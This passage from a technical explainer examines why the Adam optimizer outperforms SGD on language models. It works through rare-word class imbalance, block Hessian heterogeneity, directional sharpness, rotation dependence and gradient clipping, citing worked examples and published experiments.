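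v − m² is β times a running average of the squared difference between each new gradient and the momentum just before it. For parameter B in the example, this difference always has magnitude 3.08, so its square is 9.47. Multiplying that by 0.95 gives 8.99, almost exactly the true variance of 9. Orvieto and Gower prove that v − m² has this form only if β₁ and β₂ are equal.

They also derive the two averages from a statistical problem. Suppose each gradient comes from a normal distribution whose mean and variance change slowly. After each batch, we want to update our estimate of the distribution so that it fits the new gradient but stays close to the previous estimate. We can do this by minimizing

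−log p(g) + λ · KL(old ‖ new)

where p is the probability density of the new estimate, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and λ is the weight on staying close. The solution is Adam's update for m and the update above for the variance, with β = λ/(1 + λ). A β of 0.95 thus corresponds to λ = 19. (The paper's theorem has β = 1/(1 + λ), because the proof gives the second term a weight of 1/λ.)

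The derivation explains why an optimizer might keep these two averages. Orvieto and Gower note that it doesn't explain why the optimizer should divide m by √(m² + s²). *Why β₁ = β₂ Is Dynamically Special in Adam* (2026) adds that the derivation doesn't describe how Adam responds as gradients change over time.

Such changes matter because they raise Adam's variance estimate just as noise does. Suppose a parameter's exact gradient switches between 1 and −1 because each step overshoots the bottom of a steep valley. The estimated variance is almost 1 even though there is no noise, and with β = 0.95 Adam's steps are only 0.026 of the learning rate. Signum still takes full-length steps back and forth. The variance factor can therefore help even in full-batch training, by slowing down parameters that oscillate.

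Unequal momentum parameters make the estimate harder to interpret. Suppose a gradient stays at 1 for a long time, then drops to 0.1 and stays there. After 100 steps at 0.1, Adam's step has recovered to 0.84 of the learning rate if β₁ = β₂ = 0.95, but is only 0.11 of it if β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, because the larger gradients affect v for much longer than they affect m. *The Hidden Ratio in Adam* (2026) cites evidence that larger batches often favour values of β₁ closer to β₂.

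### A nine-dimensional test problem

Orvieto and Gower also built a small problem that reproduces the ranking of SGD, Signum and Adam. The loss is ½wᵀHw, where w is a vector of nine parameters and the Hessian H has the eigenvalues 1, 2, 3, 99, 100, 101, 4,998, 4,999 and 5,000. These are the curvatures of the loss in nine perpendicular directions. The parameters form three blocks of three, and a random rotation mixes the directions within each block but not between blocks.

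In the homogeneous version, every block has one small, one medium and one large eigenvalue. In the heterogeneous version, the first block has the three small eigenvalues, the second has the three medium ones and the third has the three large ones. Orvieto and Gower add noise by computing each gradient from a random selection of the rows of H^(1/2), the square root of the Hessian.

Without noise or momentum, gradient descent converges at the same rate on both versions, because its progress depends only on the eigenvalues and the starting distance in each direction. A constant learning rate has to stay below 2/5,000 (0.0004) to keep the steepest direction from diverging. Just below that limit, the distance to the minimum in the flattest direction takes about 1,700 steps to halve. In the heterogeneous version, an optimizer can avoid this slow progress by taking large steps in the flat block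 and small ones in the steep block. In the homogeneous version, each block contains both flat and steep directions, so a different step size for each block doesn't help.

On the heterogeneous problem, Adam clearly beat SGD after tuning, and Signum closed much but not all of the gap. The estimated variance differed in scale between the three blocks and changed during training. Orvieto and Gower tried replacing this estimate with a fixed constant, on this problem and in a language model, and found little or no improvement over Signum.

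The differences between blocks may also explain why scrambling the variance factors did so little harm in the 2020 experiments by Balles, Pedregosa and Le Roux. They shuffled and averaged the factors separately within each parameter group, such as a weight matrix, so each group kept its own average factor. Their result therefore doesn't show whether Adam benefits from taking larger steps in some groups than in others.

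## Rare words and slow learning

The nine-dimensional test problem shows that SGD can be slow even without noise if parameters differ widely in scale, but Orvieto and Gower chose those scales by hand. In a language model, these differences may come from the text. Yadav, Kunstner and colleagues proposed in *Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2023) that SGD falls behind because most words are rare. A parameter that matters for only one rare word has a tiny average gradient, so SGD moves it slowly. Adam and sign descent take steps that hardly depend on the size of the gradient.

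Rare words can explain the gap between Adam and SGD only if they together make up a large part of the text, SGD learns them more slowly than Adam does, their rarity causes the delay, and the delay is large enough to account for most of the gap. There is good evidence for the first three conditions and much less for the last.

### Zipf's law

In natural text, the frequency of the kth most common word is roughly proportional to 1/k. This is Zipf's law. With a vocabulary of d words, the frequencies are

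π_k = 1/(k · H_d), where H_d = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d

Dividing by H_d makes the frequencies add up to 1, and H_d is close to log d + 0.58. For a vocabulary of 50,000 words, it is 11.4, so the most common word makes up 8.8% of the text. The 170 most common words cover half of the text. The rarest tenth of the text consists of about 34,000 different words, each with a frequency below 1 in 180,000.

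Language models predict tokens, which can be pieces of words, but token frequencies follow much the same pattern. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024), by Kunstner and four co-authors, reports roughly 1/k frequencies with three different ways of splitting text into tokens, so the first premise holds.

Each token is a class that the model can predict, so researchers call these unequal frequencies class imbalance. Imbalance between two classes often raises the average loss only slightly. If 99% of the examples belong to one class, slow learning on the other affects only 1% of the data. Under Zipf's law, the rare classes together can make up half of the data, so slow learning on them can raise the average loss substantially.

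### Two different heavy tails

Researchers call both word counts and gradient noise heavy-tailed, but these are separate properties. Gradient noise is the variation in gradients between batches, so it disappears when every batch contains the whole dataset, whereas the distribution of word counts is a property of the text and doesn't depend on batch size.

Rare words make gradients noisy, but they don't make the variance infinite. A word with a frequency of 0.0001 appears in only about 10% of batches of 1,000 tokens, so the gradient of its parameters changes abruptly when it does. In a model that learns only word frequencies, the gradient noise is the difference between the frequencies in the batch and in the full text, a vector whose length can't exceed √2. A model can therefore have light-tailed gradient noise even when its words follow a Zipf distribution.

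### Loss by word frequency

Kunstner's team trained GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer Transformer, on Wikipedia articles from the WikiText-103 dataset, using batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens each. They sorted the vocabulary of 50,608 tokens by frequency and divided it into ten groups, each making up about 10% of the text. SGD lowered the loss on the groups of common tokens but made little or no progress on the rare ones, while Adam made progress on all ten groups. They saw the same pattern on text the model had not trained on.

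After 15,000 steps of SGD, the loss on the rarest tenth was still higher than at the start. An untrained model gives every token the same probability, which results in a loss of 10.8. A model that had learned only how often each token occurs would have a loss of about 12.7 on the rarest tenth if the frequencies followed Zipf's law exactly. So we would expect a loss above the starting value from a model that has learned that these tokens are rare, but not where they are likely to occur.

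The runs used a tuned, constant learning rate. A decaying learning rate might have helped SGD, so the size of the difference is less certain than its direction.

### Adding imbalance to images

Text differs from images in many ways besides word frequency, so Kunstner's team tested imbalance on its own by adding it to image datasets on which SGD normally does well.

One experiment combined 50,000 MNIST images of the ten digits, about 5,000 per digit, with 51,200 copies that had a small barcode in one corner. Each combination of digit and barcode was a new class, so the copies formed 10,240 rare classes with five images each and made up about half of the data. With exact gradients, a small convolutional network learned the original MNIST easily with either gradient descent or Adam. On the combined dataset, gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half, while Adam made progress on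 both halves. Both optimizers reached a negligible error within 200 steps on the barcoded images alone, where all classes are equally common, so the barcodes themselves didn't cause the difficulty.

The imbalanced subset of ImageNet had 10,217 images, with 1,300 from the first class, 650 from the second, and so on, the kth class's share being proportional to 1/k. On a balanced subset of 10,000 images, SGD and Adam trained a ResNet-18 about equally well. On the imbalanced subset, SGD fell behind, most of all on the rare classes. A vision Transformer gave similar results. SGD matched Adam on the full, balanced ImageNet, so the Transformer architecture alone isn't enough to produce a gap.

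The effect appears even in a linear model. One experiment used 22,528 random inputs, with between 2 and 2,048 examples per class. The labels were unrelated to the inputs, so the model could only memorize them. Gradient descent memorized the rare classes more slowly than Adam did. On a smaller version of the problem, gradient descent eventually learned the rare classes, but their loss took 1,000 steps to fall below its starting value.

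Imbalance had no such effect when the inputs were nearly at right angles to each other. Gradient descent can then learn each example separately, so it doesn't matter how many others share its label. This exception probably doesn't apply to language models, because a Transformer's vectors for different tokens tend to point in similar directions, more so in deeper layers.

### Reweighting, normalization and signs

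If rarity slows SGD down, giving rare classes more weight in the loss should help. Kunstner's team tried this on a small Transformer, the linear model and the two imbalanced image datasets. They multiplied each example's loss by either 1/π_k or 1/√π_k, where π_k is the frequency of the example's class, and evaluated training on the original, unweighted loss. For classes with frequencies of 0.1 and 0.0001, the first weighting cancels the thousandfold difference, and the second reduces it to a factor of about 32.

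The milder weighting beat plain SGD on all four problems, though the loss sometimes spiked. The full weighting did better still on the linear model and MNIST, but could be worse on the Transformer and ImageNet. Training on a reweighted loss optimizes a different objective, so the worse results aren't evidence against the explanation. On the fully reweighted loss itself, SGD and Adam performed similarly. Adding the weights to Adam didn't improve on plain Adam.

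The team's comparison of normalized gradient descent and sign descent also fits this. They trained only the last layer of a one-layer Transformer and split the loss by word frequency. Normalized gradient descent still made slower progress on rare words than on common ones, even with momentum, while sign descent made progress on both. Together with the image experiments, this is strong evidence for the second and third premises.

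### Why a rare word has a small gradient

In the last layer of a language model, each word k has its own vector of output weights, w_k. The earlier layers turn the preceding text into a vector x, and the softmax function gives word k the probability

p_k = exp(w_k · x) / Σ_j exp(w_j · x)

If the next word is y, the loss is −log p_y. Differentiating it once and twice with respect to w_k gives

gradient: (p_k − 1) x if k is the next word, and p_k x if it isn't
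Hessian: p_k (1 − p_k) x xᵀ

Now average over the whole text. Word k comes next at a fraction π_k of the positions. Suppose the model has learned enough to give it the probability p at those positions and almost zero elsewhere. The other positions then contribute very little, which leaves

average gradient ≈ −π_k (1 − p) x̄_k
average Hessian ≈ π_k p (1 − p) M_k

where x̄_k is the average of x at the positions where word k comes next, and M_k is the average of x xᵀ there. The gradient and the curvature are both proportional to the word's frequency. A rare word therefore has a small gradient in a direction where the loss curves gently, and a long step there would be safe.

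The approximation does not hold at the start of training, when every p_k is 1/d and the curvature is the same for all words. The differences develop only as the model learns. The approximation also requires π_k to be much larger than 1/d. In a vocabulary of 50,000, only about 4,400 words have a frequency above 1/d. They make up 79% of the text, and the derivation is unreliable for the other 21%, which contains the rarest words. Milligan (2025) reports that gradient size, curvature and word frequency also became correlated in the last layer of GPT-2 Small during training with Adam. This result appears in *What Does the Adam Optimizer Actually Adapt To?*, a master's thesis that includes and extends the 2024 work.

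### A common word and a thousand rare ones

Take one word with a frequency of 0.1 and a thousand words with a frequency of 0.0001 each, so that both groups make up a tenth of the text. To keep the arithmetic simple, give each word a single parameter w and a loss of w²/2, weight the losses by frequency, and start every w at 1. The gradient for each parameter is πw, and a step of gradient descent gives

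w ← (1 − ηπ) w

With η = 10, the common word's parameter reaches its minimum in one step. The rare words' parameters shrink by a factor of 0.999 per step, so they take 693 steps to get halfway. A higher learning rate doesn't solve this, because above η = 20 the common word's parameter overshoots further at each step. At η = 10,000, the rate that would finish the rare words in one step, the common word's parameter would jump from 1 to −999.

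In sign descent, the update uses πw/|πw|, which is the sign of w, so the word's frequency π cancels. With η = 0.01, w reaches zero after 100 steps for the common word and all the rare ones.

Global clipping does not solve this problem, because it shrinks the gradients of the common word and the rare ones by the same factor, so their ratio stays 1000:1. It makes a higher learning rate safer at first by shortening the common word's long steps, but once the gradient is shorter than the threshold, the limit of η = 20 applies again. To change the ratio, an optimizer has to treat the words separately, for instance by clipping the gradient for each token's output weights individually, as Glentis and colleagues later did.

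Kunstner's team proved a similar result for the real softmax loss, in a setting where each word has its own input and the steps are infinitely small. Under gradient descent, the loss of word k eventually falls like 1/(π_k t), where π_k is the word's frequency and t is the training time. A word with a frequency of 0.0001 therefore needs 1,000 times as long to reach the same loss as one with a frequency of 0.1. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially, at the same rate for every word. This setting favors sign descent. Because its words don't interfere with each other, gradient descent could also solve the problem with one enormous step, but in a real model such a step would make the loss on common words unstable.

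### How the cost grows with vocabulary size

In *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, Kunstner and Bach (2025) calculated how many steps gradient descent and sign descent need as the vocabulary grows. A bigram model predicts the next word from the current word alone. Their model is a table with one row per current word and one column per next word, trained with exact gradients and a squared loss. The curvature along a row equals the frequency of its current word, so in this model rare words slow training as inputs rather than as predictions.

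If the frequencies follow Zipf's law, the fraction of the initial excess loss that remains after t steps of gradient descent is

(1/H_d) · Σ_k (1/k) (1 − 1/k)^(2t)

The last factor is close to 0 for words with a rank far below 2t and close to 1 for words with a rank far above it. After t steps, gradient descent has learned roughly the 2t most common words. To bring the excess loss down to a fraction ε of its initial value, it needs about

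t ≈ ½ d^(1−ε)

steps, which is almost proportional to the vocabulary size when ε is small.

Sign descent is limited instead by its step size. With a constant step size η, it keeps oscillating around the minimum by about half a step. The more next words there are, the more entries oscillate, and their combined error is proportional to dη². Keeping this error small requires η to be proportional to 1/√d, so the number of steps grows like √d.

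The table shows the number of steps that their formulas give for ε = 0.1.

| Vocabulary size | Gradient descent | Sign descent | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 190 | 36 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 1,360 | 113 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 10,200 | 356 | 29 |

With a vocabulary ten times as large, gradient descent needs more than seven times as many steps, and sign descent needs about three times as many. Kunstner and Bach mention a 100-fold speedup for common vocabulary sizes, but that figure seems to come from comparing only the powers of the vocabulary size d, without the constants.

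The formulas were tested on real word frequencies from OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, with vocabularies of 1,000 to 31,622 tokens. After one constant was fitted per curve, the number of steps grew about as predicted. The model is still much simpler than a Transformer, because it has no layers and is trained without noise or momentum.

Sign descent's advantage on imbalanced data depends on whether rare words together account for much of the loss, as they do in text. If the frequency of the kth most common word fell like 1/k² instead of 1/k, a few words would account for nearly all of the loss. Gradient descent would then need the same number of steps for any large vocabulary, while sign descent would still need more as the vocabulary grew.

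### The minimal model

In *Provable Benefit of SignGD*, Yadav and colleagues simplified a one-layer Transformer on Penn Treebank in stages, keeping the softmax throughout. They first trained only the last layer, then removed the attention, and finally gave every word the same input vector. Sign descent outperformed SGD at each stage. The final stage gives their word-frequency model, which has one parameter θ_k per word. The gradient for θ_k is q_k − π_k, the word's predicted frequency minus its true frequency.

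A calculation for two words shows why gradient descent is slow here. With 10,000 words, the word at rank 5,000 is twice as common as the one at rank 10,000, so their parameters, which start out equal, should end up log 2, or 0.69, apart. The true frequencies differ by only 0.00001, and the gradients of the two parameters can't differ by more than that, so gradient descent with η = 2 needs about 34,000 steps to separate them. Sign descent with a step size of 0.01 needs about 460 steps, because no parameter has to move by more than about 4.6.

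Yadav and colleagues prove that the excess loss after T steps is at most

gradient descent (η = 2): d / (4T)
sign descent: (log d)² log T / (4T)

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, gradient descent is guaranteed to reach an excess loss of 0.1 after 25,000 steps, and sign descent after about 1,600. A better proof can't remove this difference, because at a fixed learning rate, the number of steps gradient descent needs to reach a small enough error provably grows almost in proportion to the vocabulary size d.

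They have no such lower bound for normalized gradient descent, so its true rate could be better than its guarantee, which is about as weak as the one for plain gradient descent. The analysis is difficult because the length of the whole gradient affects every word's step, so the model can learn the relative frequency of two rare words, lose it and learn it again.

The theory doesn't explain Adam's lead on this model either, since the best available guarantee for Adam is no better than gradient descent's.

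Rare words also make small batches harder for sign descent. A word with a frequency of 0.0001 is missing from about 90% of batches of 1,000 tokens, and each time it is missing, sign descent lowers the word's parameter by a full step, even if the predicted frequency is already right. In the experiments with 10,000 words, sign descent without momentum did worse than SGD at batch sizes of 64 and 1,024, and better at 32,768.

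### Rare words in the input

Milligan's thesis chapter on graph neural networks supports a broader version of the explanation. These networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations. The classes in the standard test datasets are often perfectly balanced, yet gradient descent made almost no progress on these datasets, while Adam worked.

The imbalance was in the inputs: each node came with a list of the words in its text, and most of those words were rare. The usual preprocessing rescales each node's list so that it adds up to 1, which doesn't make rare words comparable with common ones. When Milligan instead gave every word's column a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, both optimizers became much faster and the gap mostly disappeared. As in the bigram model, rare inputs were enough to slow gradient descent, even though no class was rare.

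Rare words occur in a language model's input as well as among the words it predicts. The embedding layer, which turns each input token into a vector, has separate parameters for each token, so splitting the loss by the word to be predicted may miss part of the effect of rare words.

### How much of the gap this accounts for

The fourth premise is the hardest to test, because no one can train a language model on natural text in which all words are equally common. The image experiments show that imbalance can create a gap, but not how much of the gap in language models it causes. Kunstner's team don't claim that imbalance is the only cause, and later experiments on genomic data and images found gaps without this kind of imbalance.

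Imbalance can also explain the dependence on batch size, even though word frequencies are the same in small and large batches. The rare words in the example above needed 693 steps to get halfway to their minimum, however many tokens each step used. On a fixed number of tokens, batches a sixteenth of the size allow 16 times as many steps, so slow learning on rare words should do less harm.

More seriously, the derivation applies only to the output weights. In GPT-2 Small these are about 39 million parameters, while the 12 layers below them have about 85 million, none of which belong to a particular word. Kunstner's team suggested that parameters in these layers may respond to common or rare features of the text, such as grammatical patterns or topics, but didn't test this.

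## Unequal curvature across parameters

Under SGD, the output weights of rare words learn slowly because the loss curves much less along them than along the weights of common words. Other parameters may differ in curvature too, for reasons unrelated to word frequency, and then the same problem would affect the whole model. A loss with two parameters is enough to show it:

f(x, y) = (100x² + y²)/2

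A loss with gradient (100x, y) has curvature 100 along x and 1 along y. If SGD without momentum starts at x = y = 1 with a learning rate of 0.01, x reaches its minimum in one step, because 1 − 0.01 · 100 = 0. But y shrinks by only 1% per step, so it takes about 460 steps to shrink a hundredfold. A higher learning rate helps only a little, because x diverges above 0.02. The best rate, just below that limit, still takes about 230 steps.

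Dividing each gradient entry by its own curvature turns (100x, y) into (x, y), and a single step with a learning rate of 1 then brings both coordinates to the minimum. Adam instead divides each entry by its typical size, which is the curvature times the distance from the minimum. At (1, 1) the gradient entries are 100 and 1, the same as the curvatures. At (0.01, 1) both entries are 1, and Adam scales them equally. Gradient size is therefore a good substitute for curvature only when the parameters are about equally far from their best values.

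As in the example with rare words, global clipping helps only until the gradient is shorter than the threshold, and then the learning rate is again limited to 0.02. Raising the learning rate doesn't get around this. With a rate of 0.1 and a threshold of 1, x never settles and ends up jumping across the minimum by 0.1 at every step. The gradient then has a length of about 5, so clipping divides it by 5. This cuts the effective learning rate to about 0.02, so y learns no faster than it would at the stability limit.

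### Why the choice of coordinates matters

Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that the new parameters are u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2. The loss becomes

f(u, v) = (50.5u² + 99uv + 50.5v²)/2

If the same valley is rotated 45 degrees, its steep and flat directions, with curvatures of 100 and 1, run diagonally between the axes. SGD's path rotates with the valley but is otherwise unchanged. The curvature along each axis is now 50.5, so dividing each gradient entry by the curvature along its axis divides both entries by the same number. This only changes the learning rate, so coordinate-wise scaling no longer has any advantage over SGD.

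*Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) gives a way to measure how much of the problem remains after Adam's scaling. If √v changes slowly enough to count as constant, Adam without momentum is gradient descent on a rescaled loss, whose Hessian has the entries

Hᵢⱼ / √(DᵢDⱼ), where Dᵢ is parameter i's √v

In the rotated example, this rescaling leaves the condition number (the largest curvature divided by the smallest) at 100. On the benchmarks where Adam stalled, the condition number was still between 100,000 and 1,000,000 after rescaling. So unequal curvature can explain Adam's lead only if the curvatures differ widely and the steep and flat directions line up with individual parameters or groups of them.

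### Different curvature in different blocks

In *Why Transformers Need Adam* (2024), Zhang, Chen and colleagues first compared the Hessian's full spectrum, the distribution of all its eigenvalues, in Transformers and convolutional networks. The spectra were similar, even though SGD did far worse than Adam only on the Transformers. The researchers then computed a separate spectrum for each block of parameters, such as the embedding layer or the query matrix of one attention layer. These spectra differed greatly between blocks in the Transformers but were similar across blocks in the convolutional networks. The paper calls such differences between blocks "block heterogeneity".

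They summarized it as the average Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how much two distributions differ, over all pairs of blocks before training.

| Model | Average distance between blocks |
| --- | --- |
| Two convolutional networks | 0.09 and 0.10 |
| GPT-2, already pretrained | 18.84 |
| MLP-Mixer, an image network without attention | 34.90 |
| BERT | 53.38 |
| GPT-2, untrained | 83.23 |
| ViT-base, a vision Transformer | 286.41 |

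(The usual Jensen–Shannon distance can't exceed 1, so these values must be on another scale, and their order is more informative than their size.) SGD fell further behind Adam as the distance grew. The result for MLP-Mixer suggests that attention isn't necessary for the effect. SGD fine-tuned the pretrained GPT-2 more slowly than Adam but reached a similar loss.

Two further experiments changed the heterogeneity deliberately. In one, Zhang, Chen and colleagues rescaled the layers of a small four-layer network trained on MNIST. The more the layers differed, the worse SGD did relative to Adam. This suggests that heterogeneity contributes to the gap, though rescaling layers also changes other things, such as the size of their gradients.

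The cleaner experiment used quadratic losses, including the heterogeneous and homogeneous nine-parameter problems that Orvieto and Gower later adopted. Both problems have the same eigenvalues and a condition number of 5,000, but only the heterogeneous one groups the eigenvalues by size into flat, medium and steep blocks. Gradient descent was far slower than Adam on the heterogeneous problem and about as fast on the homogeneous one. The same happened on larger quadratics with eigenvalues sampled from the blocks of GPT-2 and ResNet-18. The two nine-parameter problems differ only in how the eigenvalues are arranged, so the arrangement must have caused the gap there.

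The theory behind this result is weaker than the experiment. For gradient descent, the number of steps grows in proportion to the condition number κ of the whole Hessian. For a simplified Adam, which has no momentum and keeps the denominators from its first step, it is at most proportional to

r · max κ_l

where κ_l is the condition number of block l. The factor r is small if the initial gradients are roughly proportional to each block's largest curvature. Zhang, Chen and colleagues estimate that r is below 1,000 in at least two thirds of random starts on the nine-parameter problem, and take the largest κ_l to be about 1, which would make Adam five times as fast as gradient descent. But the first block has the eigenvalues 1, 2 and 3, so its condition number is 3. The bound is then 3,000, not far below 5,000, and most of Adam's measured lead is not covered by the proof.

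Adam's scaling also made the condition numbers inside the three blocks worse, by factors of about 7 to 19. Its advantage on this problem came entirely from giving different blocks different step sizes. Global clipping gives every block the same step size, so if block heterogeneity explains the gap, clipping can't close it, but using one learning rate per block might.

### The curvature along each step

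The Hessian describes curvature in every direction, but an optimizer moves in only one direction at a time. In *Toward Understanding Why Adam Converges Faster Than SGD for Transformers*, Pan and Li (2023) therefore measured the curvature along each optimizer's own step. For a direction v of length 1, they call vᵀHv the directional sharpness. If c is the rate at which the loss falls along v, a step of length a changes the loss by about

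−ac + ½a² · vᵀHv

The best step length along v is c/(vᵀHv), which lowers the loss by c²/(2vᵀHv). The gradient direction has the largest possible c, but a direction with a smaller c can lower the loss more if its sharpness, vᵀHv, is much lower.

The difference can be large when most parameters are flat. In an example similar to the one Pan and Li begin with, one parameter has curvature 100, 999 have curvature 1, and each is at a distance of 1 from its minimum. The gradient points mostly along the steep parameter and has a sharpness of 91, so the best step along it removes only 11% of the loss. The sign of the gradient has a sharpness of 1.1, and the best step along it removes all of the loss. The example favors the sign because every parameter starts equally far from its minimum.

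Pan and Li trained T5, a Transformer that turns one text into another, on a small English–French dataset. They computed the direction each optimizer would take from the same point, given the same earlier steps. The table shows one such comparison, including Adafactor, an optimizer similar to Adam that uses less memory.

| Direction of the step | Directional sharpness | Compared with SGD |
| --- | --- | --- |
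| SGD | 8.67 | 1 |
| SGD, each weight matrix normalized | 0.72 | 1/12 |
| SGD, largest 10% of gradient entries capped | 0.53 | 1/16 |
| Adam | 0.25 | 1/34 |
| Lion | 0.12 | 1/73 |
| Adafactor | 0.00006 | 1/145,000 |

Capping the largest entries is coordinate-wise clipping with a threshold that adapts to each gradient. It reduced the sharpness to a sixteenth, and SGD also trained faster with it. Global clipping only rescales the gradient, so it can't change the sharpness, which is defined along a direction of length 1. If sharpness is the problem, global clipping can only keep the steps short enough to be safe.

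Clipping a few entries works because steep curvature and large gradients tend to occur in the same parameters. In a BERT model trained to classify film reviews, removing the 1% to 3% of parameters with the largest entries in an approximate Hessian reduced its largest curvature by a factor of two to three.

Low sharpness alone does not make a direction good at lowering the loss. Adafactor nearly always had the lowest sharpness, but in many cases its direction barely lowered the loss even with the best step length, and it was sometimes worse than SGD's. A direction can have low sharpness because it is poorly aligned with the gradient. Adam also did not consistently have lower sharpness than SGD on ResNet-152, an image network, where its sharpness was 4.8, 1.2 and 0.4 times that of SGD at three points in training. Pan and Li conclude that the effect is related to the Transformer architecture.

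### Uneven gradients in fine-tuning

Tomihari and Sato (2025), in *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization*, combine the differences between blocks with the direction of the step. They take two averages of the blocks' largest curvatures, with different weights:

Λ_G = Σ (‖g_b‖² / ‖g‖²) · ‖H_b‖
Λ_P = Σ (P_b / P) · ‖H_b‖

Here g_b and H_b are the gradient and Hessian of block b, and P_b is its share of the model's P parameters. Λ_G gives most weight to blocks with large gradients, and Λ_P to blocks with many parameters. Both refer to the worst point training might visit. In the example with 1,000 parameters, treating each parameter as a block gives Λ_G = 91 and Λ_P = 1.1 at the starting point. These equal the sharpness values for the gradient and its sign, respectively.

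Tomihari and Sato prove that, if the Hessian is nearly block-diagonal, the number of steps needed to reach a small gradient is at most proportional to Λ_G for gradient descent and to Λ_P for sign descent. Both quantities average curvature over the parameter blocks, but Λ_G gives more weight to blocks with larger gradients and Λ_P to blocks with more parameters. SGD should therefore be slow when the blocks with the largest gradients also have the highest curvature. In RoBERTa, they found that a block's curvature correlates with its gradient but not with its number of parameters. The comparison favours sign descent somewhat, because the two bounds measure the remaining gradient in different ways.

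They tested the idea by fine-tuning RoBERTa on small language tasks. On RTE, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, SGD reduced the training loss much more slowly than Adam, and changing the learning rate schedule didn't help. The gap remained even though these runs used global clipping. SignSGD came close to Adam with a suitable schedule.

RTE has only two labels, in nearly equal numbers, so class imbalance can't explain the gap there, though rare words in the input could. With the same model, SGD reached a final training loss similar to Adam's on some of the other tasks.

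The architecture also affects how uneven the gradients are. Tomihari and Sato measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all gradients are equally large and close to 1 if a few parameters have nearly all of the total. In an untrained RoBERTa, it was 0.94 with normalization after each block's output is added to its input, as in the original Transformer, and 0.88 with normalization before each block. The gradients are very uneven in both cases, and Tomihari and Sato didn't show how much SGD gains from normalizing before each block.

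### Maximum-norm smoothness and rotated models

Rotating the parameter space tests whether Adam needs the model's own coordinates. Xie, Mohamadi and Li (2024) note in *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* that standard theory uses a measure of curvature that doesn't depend on the axes. This measure is the same for a loss and its rotated version, so it can't explain an advantage that disappears under rotation.

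They replace it with a condition based on the maximum norm, the largest change in any one parameter:

‖∇L(x) − ∇L(y)‖₁ ≤ H · ‖x − y‖∞

The left side adds up the absolute changes in all gradient entries. This suits sign descent, where every parameter moves by η, so the right side is simply Hη. Each step changes the loss by at most −η‖g‖₁ + ½Hη². If Δ is how far the initial loss lies above the minimum, then with the best constant η, at least one of the gradients over T steps satisfies

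‖g‖₁ ≤ √(2HΔ/T)

Halving H therefore halves the number of steps needed for the same guarantee. Xie and colleagues prove a similar result for Adam without momentum, approximating H by the sum of the absolute values of all Hessian entries. For AdaSGD, which divides the whole gradient by a single running estimate of its size, the corresponding number is the largest curvature times the number of parameters. In the two-parameter example, this number is 200 for AdaSGD whether or not the axes are rotated. For Adam, it is 101 in the original coordinates and 200 after the rotation, so Adam's advantage disappears.

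Xie and colleagues checked this on a 1,000-parameter quadratic, which they rotated by increasing amounts. The table shows both measures divided by the number of parameters.

| Optimizer and rotation | Curvature measure | Final loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adam, none | 0.012 | 0.00002 |
| Adam, weakest | 0.083 | 0.00066 |
| Adam, second | 0.51 | 0.00134 |
| Adam, third | 1.24 | 0.00183 |
| Adam, strongest | 2.60 | 0.00254 |
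| AdaSGD, any | 1 | 0.00405 |

The measure ranks the five Adam runs correctly. It is less reliable for comparing Adam with AdaSGD, because Adam did better at 1.24 and 2.60, where the measure favours AdaSGD.

On GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, Adam trained fastest, followed by AdaSGD and then by Adam on a rotated version of the loss. The measures for the final models had the same order, at 2.35 for Adam, 4.24 for AdaSGD and 14.37 for rotated Adam. But they can't be used to compare different networks. AdaSGD's number is 1.8 times Adam's on GPT-2, while on the image network ResNet-18 it is more than 400 times Adam's, even though SGD is a standard choice for such networks. Adam did reduce ResNet-18's training loss faster than SGD in these experiments, to 0.036 compared with 0.072 at a batch size of 256, but that difference is far smaller than a factor of 400.

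In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) varied which parameters the rotation mixed. Mixing all of them slowed Adam by 16% on GPT-2 and by 96% on a small vision Transformer, but had little effect on ResNet-50. Mixing only parameters in the same layer slowed Adam less. Mixing only the weights leading into the same neuron didn't slow it, and GPT-2 trained slightly faster.

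That last result is a problem for the maximum-norm explanation, because the sum of absolute Hessian entries got worse under this rotation. The sum did change as the explanation predicts in two other cases. It rose when all parameters were mixed, and it fell under a rotation chosen from the structure of the gradient matrices. Adam was faster under that second rotation than in the original coordinates, so the original coordinates are good for Adam but not the best possible.

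Maes and colleagues found the largest Hessian entries within neurons. But when they moved the parameters in random directions, the many small entries linking a parameter to other layers changed its gradient about five times as much as the entries within its own neuron. A nearly block-diagonal Hessian, with one block per neuron, would explain why mixing weights within a neuron is harmless, but theories that ignore everything outside the blocks leave out much of what changes the gradient during training.

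*On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers*, published in August 2026, reports that within a layer, the Hessian of a small network was nearly block-diagonal from the start and stayed so during training, again with one block per output neuron. A different pattern between layers was present at the start but faded. Adam also did consistently better the closer the Hessian was to diagonal, as the rotated example would lead us to expect. The paper includes a convergence result for Adam with settings tuned to the problem, but this doesn't establish when Adam beats SGD.

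### When curvature grows with the gradient

An older theory gives global clipping a larger role. In *Why Gradient Clipping Accelerates Training* (2019), Jingzhao Zhang and three co-authors assumed that the largest curvature can grow with the length of the gradient:

‖∇²f‖ ≤ L₀ + L₁‖∇f‖

Standard theory assumes L₁ = 0. When L₁ is above zero, curvature can grow with the size of the gradient, so a learning rate that is safe at the start of training may be far too low later.

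The function f(x) = (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/2 satisfies the condition with L₀ = L₁ = 1. Its minimum is at 0, where the curvature is 1, but at x = 10 the gradient and the curvature are both about 11,000. Gradient descent from x = 10 diverges if the learning rate is above 0.0018. At that rate, shrinking x a hundredfold near the minimum takes more than 2,500 steps. With a learning rate of 1 and the gradient clipped to length 1, x moves by 1 at each step and reaches the minimum in ten steps.

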